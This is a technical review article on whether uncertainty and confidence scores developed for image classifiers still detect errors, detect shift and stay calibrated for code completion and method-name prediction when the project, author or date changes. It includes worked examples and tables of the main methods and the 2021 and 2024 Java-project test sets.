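# Do uncertainty scores built for image classifiers work for code summarisation and code completion when the project, author or date changes?

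## What is being tested, and why results on images may not hold for code

An uncertainty score is a number for one output of a machine-learning model, and it should be higher when the output is more likely to be wrong. A confidence score reverses the scale, so a higher number means the output is more likely to be right. Researchers developed the best-known scores for image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. Such scores are also needed in programming tools, where models now complete code as a programmer types and write short descriptions of existing code. Two studies directly tested whether the scores still work on code when the project, author or date changes. *Estimating Predictive Uncertainty Under Program Data Distribution Shift* (Li, Chen and Yang, 2021) tested small networks, and *Uncertainty Awareness of Large Language Models Under Code Distribution Shifts*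 (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested a large language model.

Suppose a company sells a code editor that suggests the next token, the smallest unit of code, such as a variable name or a bracket. The company trained its completion model on a few large Java projects, and the editor hides every suggestion with a confidence below 80%. The filter works well enough on code from those projects. Then a customer opens a codebase from another firm, with its own helper functions and naming habits.

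*WILDS* (2020), a collection of test sets for changes that occur in practice, includes one for code completion because developers typically train these models on some codebases and deploy them on others, where performance can drop substantially. The editor can still be useful if confidence falls along with accuracy, because the filter then hides more suggestions and the visible ones are still mostly right. But if the model still assigns 95% confidence to wrong tokens, they pass the filter, and the programmer has more reason to accept them than before because every visible suggestion has passed a check.

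The customer's situation is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Code can shift because it comes from another project (project shift), another programmer (author shift) or another period (time shift).

### Three jobs for one number

The company could use the score to hide suggestions that are probably wrong. This is error detection, which works if wrong outputs get higher uncertainty than right ones. It could also use the score to learn when a customer's code has stopped resembling the training data, so that its engineers can collect new examples and retrain the model. This is shift detection, which works if shifted inputs get higher uncertainty than familiar ones, whether or not the outputs are right. Or the editor could show the confidence beside each suggestion and leave the decision to the programmer. The confidence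 then has to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the suggestions marked 80% are right.

An uncertainty score that works for one of these tasks may not work for another. Error detection depends only on the order of the scores, while calibration depends on their values. Shift detection depends on where the code came from, and code from an unfamiliar source is not always harder to complete than familiar code.

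In the 2024 comparison, no method led on every criterion, and some that ranked among the best on one did no better than the plain baseline on another. Mutation testing, which makes small random changes to a model and counts how often its output differs, ranked among the best at detecting a severe shift, but Li and colleagues rated it no better than the baseline at detecting errors. Dissector, which checks whether a model's inner layers support its final answer, ranked among the best at detecting errors but did no better than the baseline on calibration error.

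### The measures, on ten predictions

Three measures recur in this literature, and a small invented example shows how they differ. Ten completions come with these confidences, and six of them turn out right:

| Confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | right | 0.000 |
| 0.94 | right | 0.004 |
| 0.90 | wrong | 0.810 |
| 0.86 | right | 0.020 |
| 0.82 | right | 0.032 |
| 0.78 | right | 0.048 |
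| 0.74 | wrong | 0.548 |
| 0.70 | wrong | 0.490 |
| 0.66 | right | 0.116 |
| 0.62 | wrong | 0.384 |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks one group above another. For error detection, it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output has higher uncertainty (lower confidence) than a randomly chosen right one. Chance gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. For example, four wrong and six right outputs make 24 pairs. The wrong output with confidence 0.90 has lower confidence than two of the right ones, those at 0.74 and 0.70 are each lower than five, and the one at 0.62 is lower than all six. So 18 of the 24 pairs are in the correct order, which gives an AUC of 75%. The calculation for shift detection is the same, with shifted and familiar inputs in place of wrong and right outputs.

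The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. The last column of the table averages 0.245, and the single confident mistake, at 0.90, accounts for a third of the total.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, groups the outputs into bins of similar confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (outputs in bin ÷ all outputs) × |average confidence − accuracy|

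With bins 0.2 wide, the top five outputs have an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.10. The bottom five have an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.40, a gap of 0.30. Each bin holds half the outputs, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.20, or 20%.

Two variants change the confidences but keep the outputs the same. One subtracts 0.20 from every confidence. The other removes the ranking by giving every output a confidence of 0.60, the overall share of correct outputs.

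| Confidences | AUC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| As listed | 75% | 0.245 | 20% |
| All lowered by 0.20 | 75% | 0.205 | 10% |
| All set to 0.60 | 50% | 0.240 | 0% |

Lowering every confidence score halves the calibration error but doesn't improve error detection, because the order of the scores stays the same. A constant score of 0.60 is perfectly calibrated but can't separate correct outputs from wrong ones. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) likewise warns that a model can reach the best possible ECE by reporting the average for every input.

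The Brier score is harder to game in this way, but it combines the uncertainty of the outcomes, minus the resolution (how far accuracy differs between groups), plus a reliability term for miscalibration. For the original ten predictions, that comes to 0.24 − 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.25, which differs from 0.245 only because confidences vary a little inside each bin. Lowering every confidence by 0.20 cuts the reliability term to 0.01. The constant score has no miscalibration and no resolution, so its Brier score is slightly better than that of the original, informative confidences. The Brier score alone is therefore not enough to judge whether a filter will work.

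Real code models show the same split. In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested thirteen uncertainty signals on models that detect defects and vulnerabilities in code. Yang also co-wrote the other main study. They measured ranking by the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, which tracks accuracy on the remaining outputs as the least certain ones are removed. For CodeBERT, an earlier pretrained code model, several signals scored about 0.754 on this measure in vulnerability detection, while their ECE ranged from about 12% to above 35%. Almost any of those signals would therefore have worked equally well for filtering outputs, but the choice mattered a great deal for showing users a confidence percentage.

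A score can detect errors perfectly and still be poor at detecting shift. Suppose a completion model gets 50% of tokens wrong in familiar code and 55% wrong in a new project, and a score gives 1 to every wrong token and 0 to every right one. Its AUC for error detection is 100%. Its AUC for shift detection is the chance that a random token from the new project scores higher than a random token from familiar code, with ties counted as half. The new token scores higher when it is wrong and the familiar one is right, which happens in 0.55 × 0.50 = 27.5% of draws. The two tie in 50% of draws, which adds 25%, so the AUC is 52.5%, barely above chance. In general, a perfect error detector that carries no other information has a shift-detection AUC of 50% plus half the rise in the error rate.

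Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*, tested nine detection methods on code classification tasks. When they changed the grammatical structures in the programs, accuracy on one Python data set fell by as much as 15.69 points, yet the average AUC for shift detection stayed below 59% for every method. They conclude that loss of accuracy and detectability are decoupled. The two are certainly different, but even a flawless error detector would reach an AUC of only about 58% on a fall of that size, so low values are partly to be expected from the measure itself. The averages also include a data set on which accuracy rose slightly under the same kind of shift.

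### What the image experiments had found

When the 2021 study appeared, the main reference point was the work of Ovadia and colleagues at Google and DeepMind, who considered two kinds of shift. In the first, the inputs change but the correct answer is still one of the classes the model was trained on, as when a photograph of a dog is blurred. In the second, the inputs come from an entirely different source and none of those classes is correct.

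Most of their image results concern distorted pictures of familiar classes, such as a blurred dog. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. They then applied 16 types of corruption at five levels of intensity to the test pictures, producing 80 shifted versions of each test set. The plain confidence score was the highest probability in the network's softmax output, the list of probabilities it assigns to the classes. They compared this score with several alternatives. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by a constant, chosen on held-out data so that confidence matches accuracy. Dropout averages many runs with random parts of the network switched off, and an ensemble averages the outputs of separately trained networks, of which they used ten.

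The table gives the ECE across the distorted test sets. The upper quartile is the value that the worst quarter of them exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
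| Ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Every method got worse as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling takes little compute and works well on data like the training data, and it kept most of that advantage under mild distortion. Under heavy distortion its calibration error rose steeply, and on ImageNet the upper quartile of that error was more than twice the ensemble's. This happened because the scaling constant is fitted to unshifted examples, so it may not correct the overconfidence that appears after a shift. Temperature scaling still did better than the unscaled score on these images, but on a data set of advertisement clicks it did worse, with a median ECE of 11.3% against 9.7%.

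After training on handwritten digits, most methods gave high-confidence answers on a completely different set of images, for which no answer could be right because the images belonged to none of the known classes.

Ensembles came out best on most measures in that study, and five networks gave much of the benefit of ten. But on handwritten digits under heavy shift, the best method was stochastic variational inference, which learns a probability distribution over the network's weights. The group found it difficult to make that method work on larger data sets. If a ranking made on digits does not carry over to photographs, there is little reason to assume that one made on photographs carries over to Java.

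### Why code might be different

Li and colleagues gave several reasons in 2021 to doubt that results on images would hold for code. One is that the data take a different form. An image is a grid of numbers, and an experimenter can shift it by any chosen amount with a standard operation such as adding noise or rotating it. Models of code often work from a syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of a program nest inside one another, which has no comparable adjustable operation. A change to code also alters relations between parts, such as which function calls which.

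A related reason is that shifted code must still follow the language's grammar. Java's keywords and punctuation are the same in every project, and mostly the names and the arrangement vary. Li and colleagues inferred that shifts in code are generally milder than those in image research, where the shifted data may show an entirely different kind of object.

They also argued that the correct answer for code usually stays among the classes the model knows, whereas work on images and text typically tests on data whose true label lies outside them. That contrast holds for image experiments that use pictures from unfamiliar classes, but not for the 80 distorted test sets of Ovadia and colleagues, which all keep their labels. The claim about code is also more secure for predicting the next token, which is often a bracket or a keyword, than for predicting a method name, because a new project can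 easily contain one that no training project used.

The claim about mildness matters most, and it cuts both ways. A mild shift is good news for calibration, because temperature scaling held up on lightly distorted pictures. For shift detection it is bad news, since there is less to detect. How mild the shifts are seems to depend heavily on what changes:

- Author and time shift look mild in recent tests. In the code classification experiments of Shi and colleagues, accuracy moved by less than 1.6 points in either direction under both, and under time shift it rose. Plain softmax confidence detected either shift with an AUC of about 51%.
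- Project shift can be severe. In the 2021 study one model's accuracy fell from 47% to 20% when the project changed.
- A change in the kind of task can matter more than a change in the surface of the code. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had current models write programs and then judge them, and used the probability of a "yes" as confidence. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, this ranked correct programs above incorrect ones with an AUC of about 82% on contest problems and 65% on practical tasks that call software libraries.
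- Calibration can suffer when code stops being self-contained. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) reports calibration errors three to four times as large for code that belongs to a whole repository as for isolated functions. The two sets of tasks come from different benchmarks, though, so more than the context changed.

Campos and colleagues also varied the programming language, and the AUC of plain confidence fell only from 75.9% to 75.5%. This is weak evidence of robustness, because their design trains a predictor on examples in one language and tests it on another, and plain confidence learns only a single temperature from the training examples. The AUC of a predictor that learned from the model's internal activity fell from 87.8% to 79.0%, but was still higher than that of plain confidence.

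The 2021 argument is a fair reason to repeat the tests on code, but it doesn't predict the results well, because some shifts in code barely affect a model while others halve its accuracy.

### The tasks and models of the two main studies

Both studies use narrow versions of the same two tasks. In code summarisation, the model predicts a method's name from its body, although the term ordinarily means producing a short description of code. For example, given a few lines that step through a file and add one to a counter, the model should produce something like `countLines`. In code completion, the model predicts a single missing token from its context.

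In 2021 the model for method names was code2vec, a path-attention network that represents a method as a collection of paths through its syntax tree and learns which paths to weight most. The completion model was far simpler, with a layer that turns tokens into lists of numbers and a single fully connected layer on top. This difference complicates every comparison between the tasks, because some uncertainty scores are computed from a network's inner layers and the completion model has almost none. Even before any shift, on held-out code from the training distribution, accuracy was only 28% to 55% for method names and 45% to 51% for completion. By comparison, the text classifier in the study by Ovadia and colleagues got 95.5% of its unshifted cases right.

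By 2024 the model was CodeLlama-7B, a language model for code with about seven billion parameters. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it, training it further on examples of the two tasks. Without fine-tuning it scored about 1% or less on both. They measured quality with an F1 score over the parts of a name, which gives partial credit. If the true name is `countLines`, both `count` and `countBlankLines` earn some credit. Synonyms from a dictionary database count as full matches, so `countRows` would score the same as `countLines`. On unshifted code the fine-tuned model reached 68% to 74% for completion and 48% to 54% for method names. Error detection requires labelling each prediction right or wrong, so there the study counts a prediction as a mistake when it differs from the true answer.

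Both studies treat their tasks as classification. The model chooses an answer from a fixed vocabulary, and the softmax gives a probability for each candidate, so each answer has a single confidence score. This allows scores built for image classifiers to run on code with little change. It also limits how far the results apply to a paragraph of documentation or a ten-line completion, where many different outputs may be acceptable and the model produces a separate probability at every token. The 2024 study lists this as a limitation and leaves the generation of longer text to future work. In October 2026, Rathnasuriya and Yang still limited their experiments to classification, arguing that measurement problems in generative code tasks remain unresolved.

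## Choosing a score: how each is computed on a code model and what it assumes

Both main studies treat their tasks as classification, so every uncertainty score they tested starts from the same numbers. For each candidate token or method name, the model produces a logit, a raw number that can be positive or negative. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_c = e^(z_c) ÷ Σ_k e^(z_k)

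Here z_c is the logit of candidate c, and the sum is over all candidates. Suppose a completion model has only three candidates, `count`, `size` and `total`, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The 2024 study compared six ways of computing an uncertainty score for a code model. The 2021 study compared five of them, leaving out ensembles. The method that takes the least computation needs only one run of the model, while the one that takes the most needs a hundred altered copies of it.

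### Scores from a single run

The simplest score is one minus the highest probability, which is 0.33 in the example. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline for detecting both errors and shift. The score requires no extra data or changes to the model. It assumes only that wrong answers tend to get a lower top probability than right ones.

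That is a much weaker assumption than calibration. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment on handwritten digits, the wrong answers had an average top probability of 86%, yet the AUC for error detection was 97% because the right answers scored even higher. The same kind of classifier gave random noise a confidence of 91%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute such high values to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small changes in the logits into large changes in probability. In the example, raising the first logit from 2 to 4 increases its probability from 0.67 to 0.94.

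The image tasks had 10 or 100 classes. The training sets of the 2024 code study contain between 16,000 and 18,000 different tokens, and many of these can be reasonable answers in the same place. If a model gives 0.3 each to `countLines`, `countRows` and `lineCount`, its uncertainty is 0.7, although 90% of the probability is on names that a programmer might accept. The model can also be too confident when a new project uses a name missing from its vocabulary. The probabilities of the names in the vocabulary still add up to one, so a wrong name may get a high probability.

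Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax:

p_c(T) = e^(z_c/T) ÷ Σ_k e^(z_k/T)

Dividing the logits 2, 1 and 0 by a temperature of 2 changes their softmax probabilities from about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Temperatures above 1 flatten the probabilities, and temperatures below 1 sharpen them. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) called temperature scaling the simplest and fastest of the corrections they tried, and often the most effective.

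An optimiser chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy (the average of −log p for the right answers) on held-out labelled examples. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that there is exactly one best temperature as long as the model makes at least one mistake on these examples. If the model makes none, perhaps because the engineer collected too few examples, the fit pushes T towards zero and makes the model as overconfident as possible.

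They also showed that, at the best temperature, the model's average loss on the labelled examples equals the loss expected under its own probabilities. Temperature scaling assumes that the two are also equal on new inputs, but they were not on the heavily distorted images.

Temperature never changes which candidate comes first within one output. It can, however, change which of two outputs has the higher confidence:

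| | Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion A | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Completion B | 2, 1.5, −8 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Completion A has two plausible alternatives, and flattening raises the probability of both, whereas Completion B has only one. With more than two candidates, temperature scaling can therefore affect error detection as well as calibration. Rathnasuriya and Yang instead divide the finished uncertainty score by T. This can't change the order of the outputs, so their results don't show how dividing the logits by T affects the ranking.

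A large vocabulary makes the effect bigger. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.90. If one other token has the remaining 0.10, a temperature of 2 lowers the top token's probability to 0.75. If the remaining 0.10 is spread evenly over 10,000 tokens, the same temperature lowers it to 0.03. A fitted temperature would normally be closer to 1, but the same value still applies to both kinds of completion.

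In the 2024 study, Li and colleagues also changed the score. After temperature scaling, they measured uncertainty by the Shannon entropy of the whole distribution, H = −Σ p_c log p_c, which is zero when one candidate has all the probability and highest when all are equally likely. For the three-token example, it rises from 0.83 to 1.02 as the temperature goes from 1 to 2. Any difference between their baseline and temperature scaling in error detection may therefore come from the switch to entropy rather than from the temperature. Entropy can also reach 9.7 with 17,000 candidates, so it has to be rescaled to between 0 and 1 before a Brier score makes sense. Their formula doesn't include this step.

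### Dropout and ensembles

A single run doesn't show whether a slightly different model would have chosen another token. Monte Carlo dropout creates several versions of one model by switching off random units on each run. Engineers normally use dropout only during training, to keep the network from depending on any one unit. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed leaving it on after training and using the spread of answers over several runs to measure uncertainty. They showed that this approximates a Bayesian model, which keeps a range of plausible weights instead of a single set.

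A deep ensemble is a set of separately trained networks. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) start each network from different random weights and average the networks' probabilities. They recommend five networks as a default.

Li and colleagues computed the same three scores from either method. Write p_c,s for the probability of candidate c in run s (or from ensemble member s), S for the number of runs, C for the number of candidates, and p̄ for the average over runs:

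- Sampled winning score = 1 − (1/S) Σ_s max_c p_c,s
- Probability variance = (1/C) Σ_c (1/S) Σ_s (p_c,s − p̄_c)²
- BALD = H(p̄) − (1/S) Σ_s H(p_s)

BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) takes the entropy of the runs' average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of their individual predictions. The difference is the information that the right answer would give about which run's version of the model to believe. It is zero if all versions predict the same probabilities.

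Two invented cases, each with two runs and two candidate tokens, show how far apart the scores can be:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Sampled winning score | Probability variance | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both runs undecided | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs favour different tokens | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.37 |

The average prediction is 50–50 both when the runs contradict each other and when every run predicts 50–50. The sampled winning score is low when the runs contradict each other, because it averages the top probability from each run and ignores which token that probability belongs to. Variance and BALD rise when the runs contradict each other, but both are zero when every run predicts 50–50, even though the model will then be wrong about half the time if only one token is right.

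If a model splits its probability between `countLines` and `countRows` the same way in every run, its BALD is zero. This may be an advantage for method names, since a programmer might be happy with either one. For single tokens with one right answer it is a weakness, because BALD can miss errors that the plain softmax score would catch.

The variance depends on the size of the vocabulary because it divides by the number of candidates. With 17,000 candidates, the 0.16 in the table would become about 0.00002. The score would still rank the outputs in the same order, but nobody could read it as a probability of error.

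The 2024 study's formula for BALD has an extra 1/C in front of the first entropy. Used as printed, the formula would nearly remove that term and give the most confident outputs the highest uncertainty. The 1/C is probably a misprint, because the study's BALD results are close to its variance results. Rathnasuriya and Yang describe BALD in the usual way, as total entropy minus expected entropy.

Gal and Ghahramani's mathematical argument for the dropout score assumes that the model has dropout before every layer of weights. In the 2021 study, code2vec had one dropout layer and the completion network had none. Li and colleagues applied dropout at a rate of 0.5 to both when testing the method. For completion, all the resulting confidence scores fell in a very small range around 1, so they could barely be used to rank predictions. Li and colleagues attributed this to the network being shallow.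 The missing dropout is at least as plausible a cause, because the network was never trained with units switched off. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Large code models may have a related problem, which is that dropout barely changes their outputs. In 2024 Li and colleagues ran CodeLlama ten times per input at a dropout rate of 0.1. Rathnasuriya and Yang later compared plain softmax with the sampled winning score from dropout on seven models. On one of their tasks, dropout improved CodeBERT's Brier score from 0.244 to 0.230. CodeLlama's two Brier scores were 0.2251 and 0.2252, and those for DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder were just as close. These small differences are consistent with dropout having little effect on the larger models, but Rathnasuriya and Yang did not investigate the cause. An engineer can check whether dropout is active by running one input twice with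 it turned on. If the probabilities are identical, no dropout layer is active, and variance and BALD will be zero for every output.

Ensembles work with any architecture, but they assume that separately trained networks make different mistakes. Li and colleagues trained five copies of CodeLlama with different random seeds. All five started from the same published pretrained model, so they began with far more in common than networks that start from random weights, and they learned from the same projects. If a pattern in those projects is misleading in a customer's codebase, all five copies may agree on the same wrong token, and then the error won't show up in any of the three scores.

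Memory is another obstacle. At two bytes per parameter, one seven-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes. Five take up 70 gigabytes, which is more than the 50 available on the graphics card in the 2024 study.

### Label change rate: altering the model on purpose

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, borrowed an idea from software testing, where engineers plant small faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them. They made small random changes to a trained network, ran the same input through each changed copy, or mutant, and counted the answers that differed from the original:

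label change rate = mutants with a different answer ÷ all mutants

Suppose the original model completes a line with `count`, and five mutants predict `count`, `count`, `size`, `count` and `total`. Two of the five differ from the original, so the label change rate is 0.4. The score depends only on each model's most probable token, so a mutant that cuts the probability of `count` from 0.95 to 0.51 still counts as unchanged. With five mutants the score has only six possible values, and even with 100 mutants many outputs may tie at zero.

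The method was meant for adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to change a classifier's answer. The attacker looks for the smallest change that works, so the altered input should lie just past the decision boundary, where the answer changes. Moving the boundary slightly should often change the answer back.

On code, an ordinary mistake may persist when the model is slightly altered. If one helper function appears thousands of times in a model's training projects, the model may confidently suggest that function in a codebase that doesn't have it, and most mutants will do the same. On images, small alterations often changed ordinary mistakes. When Wang, Dong and colleagues altered 0.5% of the neurons in a CIFAR-10 network, the average label change rate was 5% for correctly classified pictures and 32% for misclassified ones.

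They mutated networks in four ways: adding random noise to weights, shuffling weights, swapping two neurons in a layer, and reversing the sign of a neuron's weights. They kept only mutants with at least 90% of the original accuracy, because a badly damaged mutant changes its answer on almost every input. This filtering needs labelled data.

In 2024, Li and colleagues made 100 mutants of CodeLlama with each kind of change. They give a ratio of 25% for shuffling weights and for deactivating neurons, whereas the image experiments used mutation rates between 0.3% and 5%. They also don't mention an accuracy filter. The percentages may not be directly comparable, but if the larger changes seriously damaged the model, the label change rate would partly measure that damage rather than how close an input is to the decision boundary.

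Acceptable alternatives are a problem here too. A change from `countLines` to `countRows` counts as a full disagreement, even though the F1 score in the same study counts the two names as a match.

### Dissector: agreement across layers

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *DISSECTOR*, assumed that a network becomes steadily more confident from layer to layer on an input it can handle, and makes confused guesses along the way on one it can't. To measure this, an engineer trains a small classifier, called a snapshot, on the output of each of several inner layers. Each snapshot predicts the answer from what that layer has computed so far. The method then compares the probability of the model's final answer with that of its strongest rival in the same snapshot:

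validity at a layer = p_final ÷ (p_final + p_rival)

A value of 0.5 means a tie. The published definition has separate formulas for when the final answer leads at that layer and when it trails, but both reduce to this one. The overall confidence is a weighted average of the layers' values, with weights that grow linearly, logarithmically or exponentially with depth.

For example, suppose the model's final answer is `count`, and three snapshots give these probabilities:

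| Layer | `count` | Strongest rival | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

If each weight equals the layer number, the confidence is (1 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.50 + 9 × 0.75) ÷ 15 = 0.63, and the uncertainty is 0.37. An answer that emerged only at the last layer would get a lower confidence, even with the same final probability.

This score needs several layers to compare. In 2021, Li and colleagues built snapshots from code2vec's embedding and attention layers. For the completion network they had only the embedding layer, and a single inner layer isn't enough to tell whether confidence grows from layer to layer.

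The 2024 study took its snapshots from layers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 of CodeLlama. The seven-billion-parameter version has 32 layers, so these are all in the first third of the network. A language model's predicted token may keep changing until much later, so these layers don't test the assumption across the model's full depth. Each snapshot also needs an output for every candidate, which makes it much larger for a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens than for an image classifier with 100 classes.

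The 2021 comparison slightly favours Dissector and mutation because Li and colleagues reported the best result from Dissector's three weightings and the best from the four kinds of mutation, whereas plain softmax had only one version.

### What the scores cost

The 2024 study measured these times on one set of code snippets:

| Method | Setting | Calibration (s) | Scoring (s) | Total (s) | Multiple of baseline |
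|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | one run | 0 | 65 | 65 | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | one constant | 69 | 75 | 144 | 2 |
| Dissector | 5 snapshots | 135 | 71 | 206 | 3 |
| Deep ensemble | 5 members | 3,162 | 87 | 3,249 | 50 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10 runs | 5,973 | 158 | 6,131 | 94 |
| Mutation | 100 mutants | 7,917 | 132 | 8,050 | 124 |

The totals include one-off work from the calibration column, so they overstate the delay a programmer would notice. Temperature scaling takes twice as long as the baseline, mainly because its constant has to be fitted. After that, it adds one division per logit. Dissector takes three times as long as the baseline, but this includes training the snapshots. Its scoring time is only 9% above the baseline.

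The total for ensembles is too low because the calibration figure is the average time for one epoch (a single pass through the training data), and Li and colleagues trained for 100. At that rate, the full training would take about 88 hours.

The dropout figure is harder to explain. Dropout has no constant to fit, and by the study's own estimate ten runs should take about ten times as long as one, not 94 times. The absolute times also look doubtful. The study reports 0.27 milliseconds per snippet for the baseline. A model with seven billion parameters performs roughly 14 billion operations per token, so processing a 100-token snippet in that time would require about five quadrillion operations per second, more than the study's single graphics card can deliver. The timings probably leave out part of the computation, so the multiples may be unreliable too.

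For live completion, the number of model runs per suggestion is a better guide. Suppose one run takes 50 milliseconds. Plain softmax and temperature scaling still take about 50, and Dissector takes slightly more. Run one after another, five ensemble members take 250 milliseconds, ten dropout runs take 500, and 100 mutants take five seconds, by which time the programmer has probably typed the token. Running the copies in parallel shortens the wait, but the company still pays for all the computation every time someone pauses while typing.

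Li and colleagues recommend plain softmax or temperature scaling for time-sensitive work such as online code generation. Dissector could also be fast enough, judging by its scoring time. The slower methods are more practical for jobs where no user is waiting, such as suggesting better method names for a whole repository overnight.

Wang, Dong and colleagues used a sequential test that stops running mutated copies of the model as soon as the evidence is strong enough either way, so the number of copies isn't fixed. The test still needed between 74 and 303 mutants on average to detect adversarial images, depending on the data set and the kind of change. Making a mutant took between 1 and 16 seconds and running it took less than a millisecond, so it helps to prepare the mutants in advance. But those were small image networks, and each run of a large language model takes far more computation.

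### When the weights are out of reach

A company that hosts its own model can use any of the six methods. Many instead use a model through a provider's API, which returns answers but does not give access to the weights.

| Method | Extra data needed | Access needed | Possible without the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | none | probability of the top token | yes, if the interface returns it |
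| Temperature scaling | labelled examples | all logits or all probabilities | exactly only with the full distribution |
| Monte Carlo dropout | none | control over dropout during use | no |
| Deep ensemble | training data for each member | several trained models | in part |
| Mutation | labelled examples to filter mutants | permission to change weights | no |
| Dissector | labelled examples to train snapshots | outputs of inner layers | no |

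Mattei and Loureiro show that temperature scaling works just as well without the logits if all the probabilities are available. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results gives the scaled probabilities. For the three-token example at a temperature of 2, the square roots of the probabilities are 0.82, 0.49 and 0.30. Dividing them by their sum, 1.61, gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, the same as before.

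If an interface returns only the few most likely tokens, the company cannot compute the exact result, because it depends on how the remaining probability is spread. In the earlier example, a top token's probability of 0.90 became either 0.75 or 0.03, depending on that spread. The company can still fit a correction to the top probability alone, using examples it has marked as right or wrong, as Rathnasuriya and Yang do with finished scores.

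The temperature setting that many interfaces offer uses the same formula, but users adjust it by hand to make the text more or less varied. Changing it doesn't calibrate the probabilities, because the adjustment isn't fitted to labelled data. If the setting lets the model pick a less likely token, the probability of the returned token is no longer the maximum softmax probability. Mattei and Loureiro add that language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, but that fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning can both undo this. A company should therefore check the returned probabilities on its own code before showing them to programmers.

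A customer can build a limited ensemble by sending the same code to several models, or to several fine-tuned copies if the provider offers fine-tuning. Averaging their probabilities works only if the models divide code into the same tokens. Otherwise the customer can count how many models give the same answer, which is closer to a label change rate than to BALD.

If the interface returns only text, the customer cannot compute any of the six scores in its original form and has to use scores that compare several sampled outputs.

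## Building test sets that shift by project, author and date

To test an uncertainty score under distribution shift, researchers train a model on one body of code and test it on another that differs in a known way. They also set aside a validation set, taken from the same source as the training data, to measure the model's performance without a shift. In both main studies, these sets come from the same seven open-source Java projects: the search engine Elasticsearch, the build tool Gradle, the query engine Presto, the application server WildFly, the data-processing system Hadoop, the database library Hibernate and the application framework Spring.

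### The 2021 test sets

For time shift, Li and colleagues trained on the November 2013 releases of all seven projects and tested on releases from April 2016, April 2019 and February 2021. For project shift, they trained on one project and tested on another, using three pairs of projects. For author shift, they used only Elasticsearch and picked the four people with the most commits (recorded changes). They trained on one person's files and tested on each of the other three people's files.

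| Shifted test set | Method names: accuracy before and after | Relative loss | Completion: accuracy before and after | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time: 2016 | 30.0% → 29.9% | 0.3% | 45.5% → 45.4% | 0.1% |
| Time: 2019 | 30.0% → 29.7% | 0.9% | 45.5% → 44.9% | 1.2% |
| Time: 2021 | 30.0% → 29.1% | 2.7% | 45.5% → 44.3% | 2.6% |
| Project: Spring to Gradle | 28.5% → 27.3% | 4.3% | 48.4% → 40.1% | 17.0% |
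| Project: Hibernate to Hadoop | 55.0% → 28.4% | 48.4% | 50.8% → 39.2% | 23.0% |
| Project: Presto to Elasticsearch | 47.4% → 20.1% | 57.6% | 50.4% → 40.1% | 20.5% |
| Author: first test author | 45.7% → 45.2% | 1.0% | 47.8% → 47.7% | 0.3% |
| Author: second test author | 45.7% → 24.9% | 45.4% | 47.8% → 44.8% | 6.3% |
| Author: third test author | 45.7% → 23.3% | 49.0% | 47.8% → 44.4% | 7.1% |

The relative loss depends on the model's accuracy before the shift as well as on the shift itself. On method names, one model got 28% right on held-out Spring code and 27% on Gradle, a loss of 4%. Another got 55% right on held-out Hibernate code and 28% on Hadoop, a loss of 48%. The two models did almost equally well after the shift, so a large loss can mean that the training project was easy.

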